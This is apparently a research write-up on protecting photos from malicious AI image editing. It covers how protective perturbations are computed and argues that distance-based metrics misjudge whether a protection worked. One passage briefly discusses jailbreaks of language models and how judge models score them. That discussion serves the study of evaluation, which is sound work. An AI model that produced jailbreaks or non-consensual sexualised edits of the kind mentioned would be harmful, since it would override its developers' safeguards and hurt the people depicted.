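# Defining success for image protections against malicious instruction-guided editing

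## Protecting images from instruction-guided editing

Image protection, which researchers often call image immunization, means altering a photo before publishing it so that AI image editors fail to edit it properly. The owner adds a protective perturbation, a change to the pixels that disrupts the editing software but is too faint for a viewer to notice. This is meant to stop malicious edits, meaning edits that the photo's owner or the person in it did not consent to.

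After users began asking the chatbot Grok in late December 2025 to undress women and children in real photos, it created and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to an estimate in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). An EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Unlike a ban, which acts on the tools and the people who offer or use them, a protective perturbation acts on the photo and can only work through what an editor later does with it.

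### How an editor works

An instruction-guided editor takes an image and a written request and returns an edited image. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts these requests into 21 kinds, from removing an object or changing a background to altering someone's pose or moving the camera. Brooks and colleagues established the basic approach with *InstructPix2Pix* (2022). They used a language model and an image generator to create a large collection of example edits, then trained a single model on them. The model edits a real photo in seconds, without being tuned to that photo.

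Many of these editors are latent diffusion models, and they go through roughly the same steps:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a much smaller array of numbers, its latent representation.
2. The program draws a second array of pure random noise.
3. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy array together with the image's latent representation and an encoding of the instruction. It estimates how to make the array less noisy, and the program applies a small part of that correction. This repeats, typically for a few dozen steps.
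4. A decoder turns the final array back into pixels.

Developers train the denoiser by mixing a known amount of noise ε into a clean latent z₀, giving z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1−α_t) · ε, where α_t sets how much of the clean latent remains at step t. They train the network to predict ε by minimising the squared error. Many recent editors instead predict the direction from noise towards the finished image, but they also start from random noise and take a fixed number of steps. Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*, used 28 steps for two such editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit. Other editors are autoregressive, building the image piece by piece, and some are hybrids of the two designs.

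The edited image is y = f(x, c; s), where x is the original image, c is the instruction, f is the editor, and s is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, above all the starting noise. The editor should return the same picture again if x, c and s are the same, but a new s gives a different picture, sometimes a much worse one. Yu and colleagues asked FLUX.1 Kontext to edit a photo of a plane to show it taking off, using several different starting noises. Only one of the outputs they show is satisfactory. The others contain no effective edit or make unrequested changes. Editors therefore fail on unprotected photos too, so a failed edit of a protected photo may have nothing to do with the protection.

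### Computing the perturbation

The owner publishes x + δ instead of x, where δ is the perturbation. A perturbation budget limits the size of δ. An ordinary digital photo stores each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. This limit is usually written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε here is the budget. Without a limit, the problem would be trivial, because the owner could defeat an editor by covering the face with a black rectangle.

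Two outputs matter for what follows. The clean edit f(x, c; s) comes from the unprotected image, and the protected edit f(x + δ, c; s) comes from the protected one under the same instruction. In the standard formulation, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, set out before criticising it, the owner looks for the δ within budget that drives these two outputs as far apart as possible:

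maximise D( f(x + δ, c; s), f(x, c; s) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D is some measure of distance between images, such as the squared difference of their pixel values. The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent, here run uphill. The program computes the protected edit, measures its distance from the clean edit, and works backwards through the editor to find, for every pixel value in the photo, whether raising or lowering it would increase that distance. It then moves every value by a fixed small step α in the helpful direction and pulls back any value that has left the budget:

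δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇D) )

Π pulls δ back into its allowed range, and ∇D is the gradient of the distance with respect to δ. With a squared distance, the gradient is zero at δ = 0 because the two outputs are identical there, so gradient ascent cannot start from that point. Starting from a little random noise avoids this.

*SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 steps of 1/255 under a budget of 8/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after eight steps, and the remaining twelve let other values reverse direction as the image changes around them.

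Working backwards through the editor takes the most computation, because the denoiser runs again at every step and the computer has to keep track of all the runs. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem early, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. Their method, PhotoGuard, has two versions, both of which steer the photo towards a chosen target instead of away from the clean edit.

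The encoder version attacks only the encoder, with a δ chosen to make the encoder's output for the photo resemble its output for something useless, such as a plain grey image. The denoiser then starts from a bad description of the photo. The diffusion version attacks the whole editor, with a δ chosen to make it return the grey image. Salman and colleagues could not fit the full computation for this version into the 40 gigabytes of memory on their largest graphics processor, so they backpropagated through only a few of the denoising steps. For both versions, they allowed a budget of 16/255 and took 200 steps of 2/255.

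Salman and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion v1.5, which takes a description of the finished picture, whereas later editors take an instruction. One photo showed two men watching a tennis match, and the description asked for two men in a wedding. With the encoder version of the protection, the men still appeared in wedding suits, though with visible artifacts. With the diffusion version, there were no suits. To make the comparison fair, the researchers first searched for a seed that produced a realistic edit of the unprotected photo and reused it on the protected one. The difference between the two outputs therefore came from δ and not from fresh noise, but they tested each protection with only one seed, which they had picked.

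*EditShield* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to instruction-guided editors, mainly InstructPix2Pix. It pushes the latent representation of the protected photo as far as it can from that of the original. Because an owner cannot know what someone will type, the calculation leaves out the instruction c. This is possible because the encoder processes the photo before the instruction has any effect. EditShield averages the distance over blurred, slightly rotated and cropped copies of the photo, so that the perturbation still works after such changes, and subtracts a penalty for visible change. Its perturbation budget is 4/255, a quarter of PhotoGuard's.

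Most later methods take other shortcuts through the editor. Some disturb the parts of the denoiser that link words to regions of the image, and others concentrate on the first few denoising steps. Gu and colleagues argue that a disturbance inside the editor can fade during the remaining steps. Their method, SPIN, starts from an early noisy state and branches into several random continuations. It predicts in a single jump where each continuation would end, then pushes the average prediction away from the clean edit. SPIN, which dates from October 2026, still uses one clean edit from one instruction as its reference point.

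### Who attacks whom, and what the owner does not know

The terms used in this field can confuse readers who know the research on fooling classifiers, where the attacker computes a perturbation and the model is the victim. In image protection, the photo's owner computes the perturbation, and the model is the wrongdoer's tool. Salman and colleagues call their two protections the "encoder attack" and the "diffusion attack", so a paper that reports a successful attack may mean that the photo was safe. From here on, "attacker" means the person who makes the malicious edit, "attack" means uploading a photo and typing a sentence, and "defence" means the adversarial perturbation that protects the photo.

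The owner also has to choose the perturbation before posting the photo and cannot change it afterward. Any editing happens later, out of the owner's sight.

An image's owner does not know what instruction someone will give the editor. Chen and colleagues include this in their threat model, which lists what each side knows and can do. Their protector has the editor's internal weights and plenty of computing power but does not know the instruction. Gu and colleagues do use an instruction to compute the perturbation, but they test each of their 500 images with its original instruction and five unrelated ones.

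The owner also does not know which seed the attacker will use, and an attacker who dislikes one output can try again and get a different one. Gu and colleagues test on seeds that were not used in the optimisation, which is fairer than testing on a seed that was.

The hardest unknown is the editor, because computing the gradient requires its weights, and companies do not publish the weights of the most capable commercial editors. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) assume an owner who knows only that the attacker will use some commercial service. In their tests, earlier protections had very low success rates against the editors of OpenAI, Google and xAI. An owner could estimate the gradient by sending a service thousands of slightly different photos, but they estimate that this would cost over 50 dollars per image. Their own method makes the photo trigger the service's content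 filter instead of targeting the image generator. Salman and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a perturbation will work on future models, and they propose that developers train new models so that old perturbations still disrupt them.

Attackers can also process the photo before editing it. Nasery and colleagues distinguish a weak attacker, who can use only ordinary image processing such as cropping or compression, from a strong one, who runs open-source models locally to remove the perturbation.

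The owner needs a single δ that protects the image across instructions, seeds and editors, but the standard optimisation finds a δ for one instruction, one seed and one editor.

### The set of valid edits

A valid edit is any output that carries out the instruction and keeps the rest of the image, and V(x, c) is the set of all valid edits for image x and instruction c. For example, if the photo shows a woman and the attacker types "make her a witch", a valid edit could add a pointed hat, heavy make-up, a dark robe, or some mixture of these, in many shapes and colours.

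The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. A picture of a different woman in a pointed hat is outside V(x, c), and so is a picture of the original woman in the hat if the street behind her has become a forest. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which an instruction to replace a dog with a cat should not turn the lawn into a desert.

V(x, c) depends on the photo and the request, not on the editor, the seed or the perturbation. Its size varies a great deal. "Remove the lamp" leaves little freedom beyond what to paint in the gap, while "make her a witch" allows many different results. Its boundary is also vague, because people will disagree about whether a black dress alone makes someone a witch.

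An editor produces different outputs for different seeds. Most of a good editor's outputs are in V(x, c), and the clean edit is the one that a particular seed produced. Researchers face the same difficulty when they grade editors for quality. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), a system for evaluating edits automatically, starts from the observation that many edits are acceptable and a reference image shows only one of them. Often an editing model made the reference image.

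The standard optimisation for protecting an image pushes the output away from one member of V(x, c), the clean edit, but nothing in it pushes the output out of the set. A large distance from the clean edit can therefore be misleading. In the witch example, which comes from Dong and colleagues, the clean edit gave the woman heavy witch make-up. They then protected the photo with PhotoGuard's diffusion version and, separately, with a method called Semantic Attack, and gave the editor the same instruction. The new outputs looked different, with features such as a pointed hat in place of the make-up, but both still showed her as a witch.

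## How success is measured for adversarial perturbations on classifiers

Image protection methods come from research on classifiers, which are models that take an image and return one label, such as "cat" or "school bus", from a fixed list. In that research, an adversary computes an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent work in much the same way in both fields, but the two fields measure success differently.

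### Untargeted and targeted success

Let C(x) be the label that the classifier returns for image x, and let y be the correct label. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give the adversary two possible goals:

- Untargeted success means C(x + δ) ≠ y. Any wrong label will do.
- Targeted success means C(x + δ) = y*, where y* is a wrong label that the adversary chose beforehand.

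If a classifier labels a perturbed photo of a cat "dog", an untargeted perturbation has succeeded, but one that aimed for "toaster" has failed. Sometimes only one kind of error counts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a malware detector, whose defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. In every case, a program can check for success by comparing the classifier's label with the true or target label.

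### From single images to a rate

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The adversary perturbs those 900 within the budget, and the classifier then mislabels 600 of them.

The attack success rate counts only the images that the classifier got right to begin with:

attack success rate = Σ 1(C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / Σ 1(C(xᵢ) = yᵢ) = 600 / 900 = 66.7%

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and the sums run over all the test images. Robust accuracy is the share of all N images that the classifier still gets right:

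robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1(C(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ) = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

The adversary has no reason to perturb the 100 images that the classifier already got wrong, so they stay misclassified. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give robust accuracy as the accuracy on clean images times one minus the attack success rate, which here is 0.9 × (1 − 0.667) = 0.3.

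Some researchers define "attack success rate" differently, as the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong after the perturbation. In the example, that is 100 + 600 = 700 errors out of 1,000, or 70%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) both use this definition. This rate equals 100% minus the robust accuracy. The rate that gives 66.7% generally does not, but according to *RobustBlack* (2024), it does if the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images.

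The choice of measure matters when comparing classifiers. Suppose a second classifier gets only 600 of the 1,000 images right, and the adversary flips 300 of them. Robust accuracy is again 30% and the overall error rate is again 70%, but the attack success rate drops to 50%. Only the attack success rate separates the effect of the perturbations from the classifier's own mistakes, because it counts only images that were classified correctly beforehand. Image editors also make many mistakes without any perturbation, so a success rate for image protection needs a similar correction.

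Even for classifiers, papers measure success differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do not require the original image to be classified correctly and count any change of label as a success. Dong, Fu and colleagues calculate the success rate over images that were initially classified correctly for untargeted attacks, but over all images for targeted ones.

In a stricter sense, robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that exactly is generally intractable, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images still classified correctly. The 30% in the example is therefore an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, and it applies to only one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of correctly classified images against the budget,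 because a single point on that curve can mislead. Dong, Fu and colleagues found that changing the budget or the number of attack steps can change which of two defences looks more robust.

Careless implementation can also distort the figures. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close it came to the best result in their benchmark. One standard attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on a set of small photos when they ran it from one library and 26% from another. So even a simple measure can be hard to apply fairly, and none of these difficulties concerns what counts as a wrong answer.

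### What the rate takes for granted

There is rarely any dispute about wrong answers because researchers on classifiers can usually rely on four assumptions:

1. Each image has one correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state this openly: they assume a unique, deterministic true label, for instance the one a person would give.
2. The output is discrete. Two labels are either the same or different, with nothing in between.
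3. The model is deterministic, so the same image gets the same label every time. Some defences add randomness on purpose, but that is a special case.
4. A small budget guarantees that the true label has not changed. A cat with every pixel value shifted by at most 8 out of 255 is still a cat.

These assumptions let researchers treat "different from before" as if it meant "wrong". Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separated three definitions that the literature had used side by side. Write T(x) for the true label of x. An adversarial perturbation can mean any of the following:

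- C(x + δ) ≠ C(x): the classifier's answer has changed.
- C(x + δ) ≠ T(x): the answer differs from the true label of the original image.
- C(x + δ) ≠ T(x + δ): the answer is wrong for the image that the classifier actually received.

If the classifier labels the original correctly, then C(x) = T(x). If the perturbation does not change the true label, then T(x) = T(x + δ). When both conditions hold, the three right-hand sides are equal, so checking whether the classifier's answer changed is equivalent to checking whether it is wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues find the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, since classifiers are mostly accurate and perturbations are mostly small.

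Without those conditions, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues show this for simple rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the true rule checks two features, while the learned rule checks those two and eighteen irrelevant ones. On random inputs, their formulas give an average of about ten feature changes to make the learned rule change its answer, but at most three to make it wrong. Switching on the two relevant features makes "yes" the correct answer, but the learned rule usually still answers "no", so it becomes wrong without changing its answer.

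### Small perturbations that change the true label

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) found the same kind of error in image classifiers. The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly allowed budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the most similar digit of another class and altered the image to look more like it, within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and the researchers counted the true label as changed when at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

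The program changed the label for 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3 and for 37% at 0.4. The handmade alterations changed it for 88% at 0.4. The people had no trouble with the task itself, since they all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

One classifier in the study had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could change its answer from the correct label. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its answer even where a person would change theirs. Robust accuracy computed from the original labels counts many of those errors as correct.

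Perturbations can easily change the true class of an MNIST image because a few strokes separate one digit from another, and a budget of 0.4 is more than twelve times the 8/255 common in image protection. They are less likely to change what a photograph shows, but they still can. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a change of 16/255, the same budget as PhotoGuard's, made a photo of a cat look like a shower curtain print. Both "cat" and "shower curtain" are valid labels in the dataset.

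Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different ones would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could label a new image by looking up its nearest neighbour. The same reasoning applies to edited images. A distance measure that always placed valid edits nearer to the clean edit than invalid ones would amount to a perfect test of whether an edit is valid.

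### When the output is an image

All four assumptions fail or weaken for an editor. First, an edit has no stored correct answer like the label "cat" in a classifier's test set. An instruction such as "make her a witch" is a condition that the output has to meet. The natural counterpart of untargeted success is therefore an output outside the set of valid edits, f(x + δ, c; s) ∉ V(x, c). No program can look up V(x, c), so a person or a model has to judge whether the output is valid.

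The step from "different" to "wrong" also fails for editors. It works for a classifier because, if the old label was right, every other label is wrong. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), which attacks models that write text, notes that a classifier has a finite set of possible outputs while text has an almost infinite one. Images are at least as varied, and many different images can be correct for the same instruction. A protection that pushes the output as far as possible from the clean edit is using the first of the three definitions above, a changed answer, but it maximizes a distance instead of only requiring the output to differ. For an editor, a larger distance doesn't reliably mean a wrong answer.

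Randomness further weakens a test that only checks whether the output changed. If each output uses a fresh seed, even a perturbation of exactly zero would pass. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the seed, and Gu and colleagues give the clean and the protected photo the same sampling noise. But almost any perturbation will still alter some pixel of the output, so the test remains nearly impossible to fail.

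Random sampling also makes it unclear which inputs were "right beforehand". A photo might give a valid edit for seven seeds out of ten without protection and for two out of ten with it. The classifier formula cannot count such a photo unless the researcher picks one seed and calls the result right or wrong. One wrong label proves that a perturbation fools a deterministic classifier, but one bad edit does not prove that a protection works, because the attacker can try again.

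Edits also vary in quality. An attacker may accept a witch with a slightly smeared cheek but not one with a smeared face. Any yes-or-no verdict needs a cutoff between the two, and researchers who choose different cutoffs will report different success rates for identical pictures.

Targeted success carries over to image editing better than untargeted success does. The diffusion version of PhotoGuard aims for a plain grey picture, which would be a valid edit for almost no instruction, so an output that reaches the target has certainly failed as an edit. But outputs often fall short of the target. For example, edits of images protected by PhotoGuard's encoder version included wedding suits with artifacts. Such outputs are neither the target nor a clean edit, so someone has to judge whether the protection succeeded.

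### A fixed threshold for disrupting deepfakes

*Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) studied an easier version of this problem, before editors took written instructions. It protected photos against image-translation networks, older models that make one kind of change from a fixed set, such as blond hair or a smile. As Ruiz et al. define them, these networks take no seed, so each photo and choice of change has a single output, which they call the ground truth.

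They consider a disruption successful if it corrupts the output so visibly that a viewer notices the alteration and distrusts the image. To measure this, they calculated the L² distance, which adds up squared pixel differences, between the outputs from the protected and original photos. They counted every distance of 0.05 or more as a success. They chose this cut-off because distortions above 0.05 were very noticeable on a scale of example pictures made with StarGAN, a network that changes hair colour, age and gender. They then applied the same cut-off to all four networks in their tests.

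With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and 20 optimisation steps, every output from StarGAN and two other networks passed the threshold, but only 34.9% did for the fourth, GANimation, which changes facial expressions. Doubling the budget raised this to 93.9%. At the smaller budget, GANimation's average distance was 0.046, just under the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would probably have given a much higher success rate for the same images.

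The threshold is a reasonable stand-in for the definition under their conditions, because a network that can only turn hair blond, and always does it the same way, leaves little room for a good output that is far from the reference. But if adding a smile changes only a few pixels around the mouth, an output with no smile could stay under 0.05 and count as a failed disruption, even though the requested edit didn't happen.

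With an instruction-guided editor, the threshold can also count a successful edit as a disruption, because two seeds can produce two good images of a witch that differ in almost every pixel. Many papers on image protection use measures that compare two images, such as PSNR and LPIPS, and these have the same weakness if the clean edit is the only reference.

### Lost meaning in machine translation

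A sentence can have many correct translations, so success against a machine translation model can't be defined as moving the output away from a single right answer. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) counts a perturbation as successful if the altered sentence keeps the meaning of the original but its translation loses that meaning. The requirement to keep the original meaning replaces the small perturbation budget, because changing one word is enough to turn "he's very friendly" into its opposite, and a model that then translates the new sentence differently has made no error.

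They put numbers on both conditions. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and the altered sentence, from 0 to 1. Let s_before and s_after be the similarity of the model's translation to a human reference translation, before and after the alteration. The relative loss on the output side is

d = (s_before − s_after) / s_before, or 0 if the score did not fall,

and the perturbation succeeds if s_src + d > 1. Rearranged, this is d > 1 − s_src, meaning that the translation has lost more than the input did. Dividing by s_before makes attacks on different models and languages comparable. A model that scores high to begin with has further to fall, so the raw drop would make an attack on it look more effective than an attack on a model that scores low.

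The criterion is weaker than it sounds because it sets no minimum for the damage. It only requires the translation's relative loss in score to exceed the input's loss in similarity. One attack swapped neighbouring letters inside words, which barely bothers human readers. On one of the Czech-to-English models, it left the input with a similarity of 0.83 and lowered the translation score by 24% on average. These sum to 1.07, above the threshold of 1, so the attack counts as a success even though the translations kept about three quarters of their original score.

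Comparing outputs with a reference translation also raises the earlier problem of assuming a single correct answer. In one example from the paper, a French sentence means "It was in July 1969", and the model translated it as "This was in July 1969." After the letter swaps, the output became "This is. in 1969.", which is ungrammatical and omits the month. The computed loss was still zero, because the reference was "This is from July, 1969" and this output matched its letter sequences at least as well as the original, good translation had.

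Because automatic similarity is only a substitute for human judgment, Michel and colleagues had people rate sentence pairs on a six-level scale, from completely different meaning to essentially equal meaning in well-formed language. A third rater decided when two disagreed. The best automatic score, chrF, which compares short runs of characters, correlated with these ratings at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. This makes chrF useful for comparing averages over thousands of sentences but unreliable for any single sentence.

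Their criterion is still quite useful for image protection because it tests the input and the output separately and defines failure by meaning. However, image editing usually has no human-made reference output, so the edited image would have to be compared with the instruction.

### Harder to define and harder to evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that what happened with translation is now general. They consider adversarial problems on generative models harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones on classifiers, which themselves remain largely unsolved. They write mainly about language models, and one of their cases is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer wants it to withhold. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Early studies searched the replies for fixed phrases,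 and later ones mostly ask another language model to judge them. According to Rando and colleagues, such judges often count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score and still miss harmful outputs that the judge misses.

Image protection falls between the classifier and language-model problems. The owner's perturbation has a strict budget, as with classifiers. The attacker's changes are unbounded, which is one of the difficulties Rando and colleagues list, because the attacker can type any instruction and draw any number of seeds. The output is also as open-ended as a language model's.

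Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that nothing has got worse, since small perturbations on classifiers were always a toy problem and the new, real problems are naturally harder. This is a fair point about image protection too, because an easily computed success rate is no help if it measures the wrong thing. Rando and colleagues advise keeping two aims apart. Demonstrating a real danger can be worthwhile without an exact measure of harm, but scientific progress needs well-defined problems on which people can compare methods. Image protection has both aims, since the owner wants to know whether a photo is safe, and researchers who rank protections by success rate need a definition that would give another laboratory the same ranking.

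The table below compares the two cases on the points that such a definition has to settle.

| | Classifier | Instruction-guided editor |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | One correct label per image, stored with the test set | A set of valid edits, V(x, c), which nobody can list |
| Failure | Any wrong label, or the wrong label that the adversary chose | An output outside V(x, c); for Dong and colleagues, one that misses the instruction or is too degraded to use |
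| Judge | A program that compares two labels | A person or an AI model that looks at the picture; Gu and colleagues use the consensus of two AI models |
| Randomness | Usually none: the same image gets the same label | A new seed gives a new output, so success is a matter of probability |
| Baseline | The images that the classifier got right before the perturbation | The edits that work on the unprotected photo, which vary with the seed |

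## Scoring a protection without a judge: distance from the unprotected edit and agreement with the text

No program can look up the set of valid edits, so an automatic score has to compare the protected edit with something else. Most researchers compare it with the clean edit, the picture that the same editor makes from the unprotected photo. Others compare it with the text of the request. A computer can make either comparison thousands of times without a person or an AI judge looking at the pictures, but both comparisons can give a useless protection a good score.

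### Measuring the distance between two pictures

The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For two pictures of the same size, the program subtracts each pixel value in one from the matching value in the other, squares the differences and averages them. This average is the mean squared error, MSE, and

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE )

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary photo. The unit is the decibel, and a higher number means that the pictures are more alike. At 20 decibels the typical difference (the square root of the MSE) is a tenth of the full range, about 25 out of 255. At 30 decibels it is about 8, and at 10 decibels about 81.

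The structural similarity index (SSIM) works on small patches. For two matching patches a and b,

SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ( (μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂) )

Here μ is a patch's average brightness and σ² its variance, which reflects contrast. The covariance σ_ab is high when the light and dark parts fall in the same places in both patches. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable when a patch is almost black or almost flat. The program averages the result over the whole picture, and two identical pictures score 1.

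LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects. It compares the network's internal responses layer by layer and adds up the differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical pictures score 0 and a higher score means a bigger difference. Papers on image protection often add two more similarity measures. FSIM compares edges and other low-level features, and VIFp estimates how much of the visual information in one picture survives in the other.

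If a perturbation had no effect, the clean edit and the protected edit would be identical, provided both used the same seed. PSNR would be infinite, SSIM 1 and LPIPS 0. Researchers therefore read low similarity as a sign of strong protection. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) states that a large deviation from the clean edit "signifies a successful defense".

The same measures are also used to check that the perturbation is faint. PSNR should be high between the protected and original photos, but low between their edits. On an editor built on Stable Diffusion 3, the photos that Gu and colleagues protected with SPIN had an average PSNR of 35.44 against the originals, a typical difference of about 4 out of 255. The edits of those photos had an average PSNR of 11.20 against the clean edits, a typical difference of about 70.

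The practice is still common. Gu and colleagues (October 2026) report all five measures alongside a judged success rate. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, use the same five to test a single perturbation that an owner can add to any photo. They also compare each edit with the original photo. *PREEMPT* (2026), which proposes a common test for different kinds of protection, describes the usual procedure as one edit followed by one similarity score. It objects that each research group picks its own measures, which prevents direct comparison of results.

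### Large distances from edits that worked

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, compared two protections on a portrait with the instruction "Let the person wear a hat". Under the first, which they count as a genuine success, the output had a PSNR of 16.44 and an SSIM of 0.869 against the clean edit. Under the second, the editor added the requested hat, in green, and the output had a PSNR of 11.60 and an SSIM of 0.746. Lower scores count as better protection, so the protection that failed scored clearly better on both metrics. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger distance to the colour of the hat, which was different in the clean edit.

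The witch example from Dong and colleagues has the same problem. PSNR was 14.50 for PhotoGuard's diffusion version and 21.32 for Semantic Attack, so the mean squared error was almost five times as large for PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard therefore ranks far ahead on PSNR, although the attacker got a witch both times. LPIPS was high for both outputs, so both protections would have counted as successes by that measure. Dong and colleagues found the same thing with a second instruction, "convert to watercolor".

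A distance can also miss a protection that worked. One of the 25 instructions in the tests by Wang and colleagues is "Let the person wear earrings". Suppose the earrings cover half a percent of the picture and change the pixels there by about 100 out of 255. If a protection stops this edit completely and alters nothing else, the MSE between the protected and unprotected outputs is 0.005 × 100² = 50, which gives a PSNR of 31 decibels. Gu and colleagues report averages of about 11 to 21 decibels for real protections, so a perfect result on the earrings would look like almost no protection.

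Such errors might cancel out in an average over many images. One way to check is to compare the distances with the Immunization Success Rate (ISR), the share of protected edits that AI judges find to miss the instruction or to be too degraded to use. Dong and colleagues report both measures on InstructPix2Pix for MIST and ACE, two protections designed mainly to stop people from retraining a model to imitate a person or an artist. MIST had a higher LPIPS than ACE (0.4420 against 0.4258) but a lower ISR (64% against 68%), which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that a distance can mislead.

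This gap of four percentage points is weak evidence, because it amounts to four of the 100 test images and chance could easily produce that. A more striking comparison, which Dong and colleagues do not discuss, is that PhotoGuard's encoder version had the second-highest ISR, 75%, even though its LPIPS of 0.3801 was lower than that of five of the other seven methods. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between LPIPS and ISR is about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

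Gu and colleagues used 500 images, which makes their figures steadier. The table below gives some of their results for the Stable Diffusion 3 editor when the attacker types the same instruction the owner used to compute the perturbation. SIFM is Dong and colleagues' protection, and AdvDM is an older method that disturbs the denoiser's predictions.

| Change to the photo | PSNR against the clean edit (lower = better protection) | LPIPS against the clean edit (higher = better protection) | ISR |
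|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20.78 | 0.280 | not reported |
| EditShield | 19.88 | 0.3176 | 60% |
| Semantic Attack | 17.56 | 0.4535 | 68% |
| MIST | 14.09 | 0.5251 | 56% |
| SIFM | 15.92 | 0.4988 | 82% |
| AdvDM | 13.54 | 0.5391 | 84% |
| SPIN | 11.20 | 0.6730 | 90% |

MIST moved the outputs further from the clean edits than Semantic Attack did on all five measures, but its ISR was 12 points lower. With 500 images, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Of the ten protections that Gu and colleagues compared, MIST had the lowest ISR, but ranking them by distance alone would have put it near the top, since its LPIPS was the third highest.

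### How far random noise moves the output

Almost any change to the photo changes the edit, so a distance should count only above some baseline. Gu and colleagues set this baseline by adding random noise within the same budget as their own perturbation. By the table's measures, the noise moved the outputs of the Stable Diffusion 3 editor nearly as far as EditShield's carefully computed perturbation did. They report no ISR for the noise, so it is unknown how much of EditShield's 60% the noise alone would have reached.

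The floor set by random noise depends on the editor. On InstructPix2Pix, random noise gave a PSNR of 19.84 and an LPIPS of 0.195, while EditShield reached 16.06 and 0.4199, a clear difference. Chen and colleagues developed EditShield mainly for InstructPix2Pix, which may explain this. An LPIPS of 0.28 would therefore be a modest effect on InstructPix2Pix but no better than noise on the other editor, and readers can't tell which applies unless the paper also reports the floor.

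Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, use a different kind of floor. They train the editing model to respond to a protected photo with a high-contrast pattern instead of an edit, then test whether an attacker can remove this behaviour by retraining the model. Their score is the LPIPS between the edits of the protected and original photos, made with the same seed. The floor is 0.225, the average score when the model has had no such training and the owner's perturbation is the only protection. They consider the protection removed if the score falls to this floor or below.

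One variant of Kang and colleagues' training damaged the model so badly that it could no longer reproduce ordinary, unprotected images. After 20 rounds of the attacker's retraining it still scored 0.291, which counts as protecting images by their threshold. They recognise that this score came from the broken model and not from the protection. They also concede that the score does not distinguish the intended pattern from an edit that has dissolved into texture. This does little harm in their case, because either outcome spoils the edit, but the same kind of confusion makes the distance unusable in the hat example, where it does not distinguish a missing hat from a green one.

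### The case for distances

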